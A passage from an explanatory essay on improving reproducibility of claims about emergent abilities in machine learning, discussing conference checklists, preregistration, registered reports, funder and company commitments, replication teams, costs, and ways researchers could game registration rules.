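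Coakley and colleagues did not measure error bars or seeds. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) lists random seeds among the least reported items in 168 papers on algorithms inspired by natural selection. A positive answer may also mean little. Coakley and colleagues counted any link to code, even a broken one, whereas *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports publicly available code for only around half of the papers it examined. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". In 2024, NeurIPS tried a language-model assistant for its checklist. The assistant could detect whether a paper claimed to report error bars, but not whether they came from real runs.

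Even with error bars, the dispute over metrics would still have happened. If OpenAI had trained twenty copies of every GPT-3 model, exact-match scoring would still not have shown the small models' progress on addition. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues make the general point in *Rigor in AI* (2025) that researchers can apply statistical methods correctly to a benchmark that doesn't measure what they think it does.

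NeurIPS tried preregistration in workshops in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe these workshops as small initiatives that drew few submissions compared with the main conferences. They say the same of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results. They add that AI research venues do not currently require preregistration.

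The Reproducibility Challenge will become an official track of this year's NeurIPS conference, eight years after it started, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026). The organisers had found that researchers get little credit for reproducing a paper, because the field rewards novelty, so they gradually added a journal publication and a place on the conference programme. Anyone reviving the preregistration workshop would probably need to offer similar rewards. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as confirmations, but the original claim must date from 2025 or later, which excludes the 2022 claims about emergent abilities and grokking.

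NeurIPS (2026) also lets authors label a submission "Negative Results", but only if the result contradicts a widely held belief. A result that merely differs from what the researchers expected does not qualify. A team whose results meet its kill criterion and refute its own little-known hypothesis would therefore struggle to publish, although preregistration is supposed to make such results public. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) proposes a track for papers that challenge published work, which would help critics but not this team.

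A conference could start by adding to its checklist how many training runs were done at each model size and why, what result would have refuted the main claim, and when and where authors recorded both in advance, if they did. Vaccaro similarly recommends that authors at least disclose whether they preregistered and, if not, explain why. These answers take minutes to write, as a description of hardware does.

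### Journals

Registered reports, in which the journal accepts the plan before the results exist, require more work because reviewers assess each study twice. They can ask for changes before approving the plan, and after the experiment they check that the authors followed it and that the conclusions fit the data.

This format lets outsiders criticise a kill criterion while the authors can still change it. A reviewer of DeepSeek's plan might have asked for a test of the base model, and a reviewer of Opus and Lu's might have noticed that the dip test lacked power. The authors also have no reason to hide a negative result, because the journal has already accepted the paper.

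The main obstacle is slow review. ICML's 2026 deadline for papers was January 28, and authors learned the decision on April 30, 92 days later. Two rounds at that pace would take six months, while Thomas and colleagues found that the median wait for the next model was about ten days. TMLR, the journal that reviews papers for the Reproducibility Challenge, accepts submissions all year, so it would suit the format better than a conference with one deadline.

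Researchers also may not know enough to write a full plan. Vaccaro's template allows a staged plan with rules for what happens after a pilot. A team looking for a jump in performance could promise to add a larger model if its largest model succeeds in fewer than one in ten pilot runs. Reviewers would approve that rule along with the rest of the plan.

Many papers still lack more basic information. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a preregistered audit, identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Reasoning models can often run with reasoning on or off, but only 21.2% of the full texts about them disclosed the setting. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

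The audit also found that the median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best available on an index that combines many benchmarks. This figure depends partly on estimated evaluation dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Emergence research may have better reporting habits than these applied fields. Even so, journals should require the model version, the date and the settings first, because without them nobody can tell whether a later study is a replication. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist and want editors and reviewers to enforce it.

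### Funders and governments

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that weak standards and the volume of papers make it unnecessarily hard for policymakers to know which findings about AI to believe. The yearly number of publications in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 12 to 34% in the six other fields they examined. They want governments to demand higher standards, including preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results. They acknowledge that a preregistration mandate would need the agreement of reviewers and publication venues. They also cite research in which scientists reported that preregistration made projects longer and more stressful but still recommended it.

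Their evidence comes from other sciences, and some of it supports a different remedy. One of their main examples is a 2010 economics paper by Reinhart and Rogoff, which linked high public debt to low growth and influenced austerity policies. Economists who tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors. Sharing data and calculations helps others find such errors, which a registered plan does not prevent.

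The *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking* required authors to share their data, but nobody enforced the rule. A 2006 study found archive entries for only 68 of the 266 articles that needed one, and the researchers could replicate 14 of 62 empirical studies.

Funders are well placed to enforce a plan, because they see it before the work starts and control the money. Vaccaro suggests that they make preregistration a condition of grants for experiments on AI agents, as health funders already do for clinical trials. A funder could also hold back the last payment until the team has reported every registered run. Gringras and Salahshoor would require grant recipients to disclose the models and settings they use, and would have funders pay for access to current models.

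A requirement for more training runs would be hardest for university groups with little computing power to meet. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams propose that publicly funded computing centres provide the extra computing power. A government mandate covering all AI research would still be too broad, since it would burden exploratory work that nobody relies on yet. A narrower rule could cover only the studies that an agency cites as evidence for a regulation.

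### A team that replicates other people's work

Checking plans and repeating experiments could also be somebody's job. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a forum post from 2026, a researcher announced applications for funding to set up a team that replicates AI safety papers. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* gives five criteria for choosing papers:

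- how much the paper shapes discussion, policy or company practice
- how much other important research depends on it
- how likely it seems to fail to replicate or generalise
- how much time and money a replication would take
- how recent it is, since a replication within weeks of publication is the most useful.

The team would first rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, then look for weaknesses, such as a missing baseline or an effect confined to one model family. Checking for a missing baseline might have caught the problem with the "aha moment" claim, and checking other model families applies directly to emergent misalignment. Because the team would favour papers that look vulnerable, the share that failed would not be a fair estimate for the whole field.

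Some people suggested paying bounties for replicating papers. The researcher replied that the incentives for outsiders are too weak and that large replications would be hard to organise this way, because the computing for even a minimal replication could cost thousands of dollars. The community might still vote on which papers to replicate.

Readers raised several doubts. One asked for an important safety paper from the past five years that had gone unquestioned for too long. The researcher named a study of adversarial training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The study's authors later admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading. Another reader thought that AI companies already replicate useful techniques when they adopt them. The researcher doubted this and pointed out that outsiders would not see the results anyway. A third objection was that important findings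 attract scrutiny without any special effort. The researcher answered that it is better to check them before others build on them.

The history of emergence claims supports both sides of that last exchange, since outsiders tested the "aha moment" claim quickly but didn't test the weight norm claim until years later.

The post warns that it may be unclear what a failed replication implies. The original authors could settle that in advance by stating a replication threshold, like the one sketched for emergent misalignment.

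### AI companies

Companies make some of the best-known emergence claims, often about a large model that they train only once. They can still commit to a test plan before training ends. In the plan, they would fix the prompts and the scoring rule, forecast the score from smaller models, include the same test on the base model, and state what score would refute the claim. They should limit the claim to this one model. A company that wants to keep the plan secret could register only a hash of it and publish the text when it releases the model. An outside evaluator could then run the test.

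Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also publish safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Such a threshold can serve as a kill criterion for the claim that a new model lacks the ability, but only if the policy, or a dated plan under it, specifies the tests and the passing score in advance. A threshold such as "gives significant help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon" fixes only the topic, so the company can still choose the tests and the score after it has seen the model.

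The advance statement also has to specify how hard the testers will try to draw out the ability. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, which observed that models often fail without tools or other aids but succeed with a better set-up. They also cite METR, another evaluator, which found that on some tasks changing the set-up mattered much more than changing the model version. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers check that their method can detect such an ability. For instance, they could fine-tune a copy of the model to have a similar but harmless ability and confirm that the method detects it.

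A research team can leave a claim undetermined, but a company has to decide whether to release the model. Its policy should therefore state in advance what happens after an unclear result. If the company treats "undetermined" as "below the threshold", weak tests will make its models look safe. Treating it as "above the threshold" gives the company a reason to pay for better tests. Another problem arises if the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the score. The company could reduce this problem by letting outsiders do the scoring and by applying policy changes only to models it has not yet tested.

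### What compliance costs

The requirements can be light, medium or heavy, and the right level depends on the claim.

| Level | What the authors do | Main cost | Who checks | Suitable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Write down the claim, metric, baseline, number of runs and kill criterion in a dated public file | Probably a few hours of writing | Conference reviewers | "This ability jumped in the models we trained" |
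| Medium | Also register the plan with a third party, add controls, and train about twenty seeds at every size they can afford | Hours or days on one chip for tiny models, much more for larger ones | Reviewers who compare the plan with the paper | "This ability emerges sharply in this model family" |
| Heavy | Also submit a registered report and wait for two outside replications | Months of review, and often thousands of dollars per replication | A journal and other research teams | "This happens in language models in general", or any claim behind a regulation |

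For tiny models like those of Li and Sreedhar, even the medium level is cheap. For larger models, the cost can be roughly estimated from the arithmetic that training requires, which is about six operations per parameter per token. Suppose a model is trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, using chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. One run then costs about $2 at 100 million parameters, $170 at 1 billion and $17,000 at 10 billion. The cost rises a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in size because the larger model is also trained on ten times as much text.

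Training one model at each of these three sizes would cost about $17,000 in total, and twenty at each would cost about $337,000. But training twenty seeds at each of the two smaller sizes and one at the largest would cost only about $20,000, a fifth more than one run at each size. The extra runs are worth the money if the ability begins to appear at 1 billion parameters, but not if it appears only at 10 billion.

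AI agents have made some outside checks cheaper. In July and August 2026, participants in an event on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used coding agents to test papers accepted at ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The organisers' page, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants. The credits came to at most $15,000, or about $7 per paper, not counting participants' time or what they paid for their agents.

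In ICML 2026 Agent Repro (2026), an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. The rules awarded two points for fully reproducing a claim and two for fully falsifying it, so participants had no reason to prefer either outcome. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single attempt is not reliable enough to settle a claim. A toy-scale reproduction earned one point, but it may prove nothing about an emergence claim, because the ability may not exist at that scale.

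Agents need fixed criteria as much as people do. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, sets its criteria for success before grading and never loosens them. For a result that varies by chance, the top score requires a fixed seed or an average over runs. A single unseeded result that meets the criteria scores one point less.

### Gaming the rules

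A team can comply with a registration rule by filing a plan too vague for any result to refute its claim. Reviewers of a registered report can reject such a plan, but ordinary registries don't judge quality. One defence that would take little work is to require every plan to include a made-up set of results for which the team's own analysis code returns "refuted". A team that can't produce such a set has no criterion for refuting its claim. A reviewer would still need to look for criteria that would almost never be met, because the made-up results don't show how likely a refutation is.

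Researchers can also run the experiment many times and register only the version that worked. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers report the history of their pilot tests. She admits that dishonest researchers can lie about this history, but argues that a record makes lying riskier, especially if they must also share their raw outputs.

NeurIPS already collects information that could reveal unreported runs. Under item 8 of its checklist, authors should report the computing used for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the project needed more computing than the reported experiments did, for example because some experiments failed. If each run took 3 hours on one chip and the whole project used 600 chip-hours, the team had enough computing for 200 runs. If they report only 20, they should explain the other 540 hours. The check depends on authors reporting the total honestly,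 but a funder or university could compare that total with the computing bills.

AI tools make it easier to file multiple plans and cite only the one that fits the results. An agent could write a hundred plans for the same experiment, each with a different threshold or predicted direction. ICML (2026) says generative AI has worsened a similar problem with papers, "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme. In response, it treats all of an author's 2026 submissions as prior work.

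Registries and journals could adapt that rule by requiring every paper to list all its authors' registrations on the same question, including abandoned ones. Readers could then demand stronger evidence from a team that had filed ten plans than from a team that had filed one. Someone could still file plans under a colleague's name, so registries would also need to search for nearly identical plans filed from different accounts.

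Language models could do some of the checking. On a test set of papers, the method of Coakley and colleagues achieved an F1 score above 90% for six of nine items. F1 penalises both missed items and false detections. A similar tool could compare each registered plan with the finished paper and list the differences for a reviewer to judge. It would probably detect a switch of metrics, but it could not detect a training run that the authors never mentioned.
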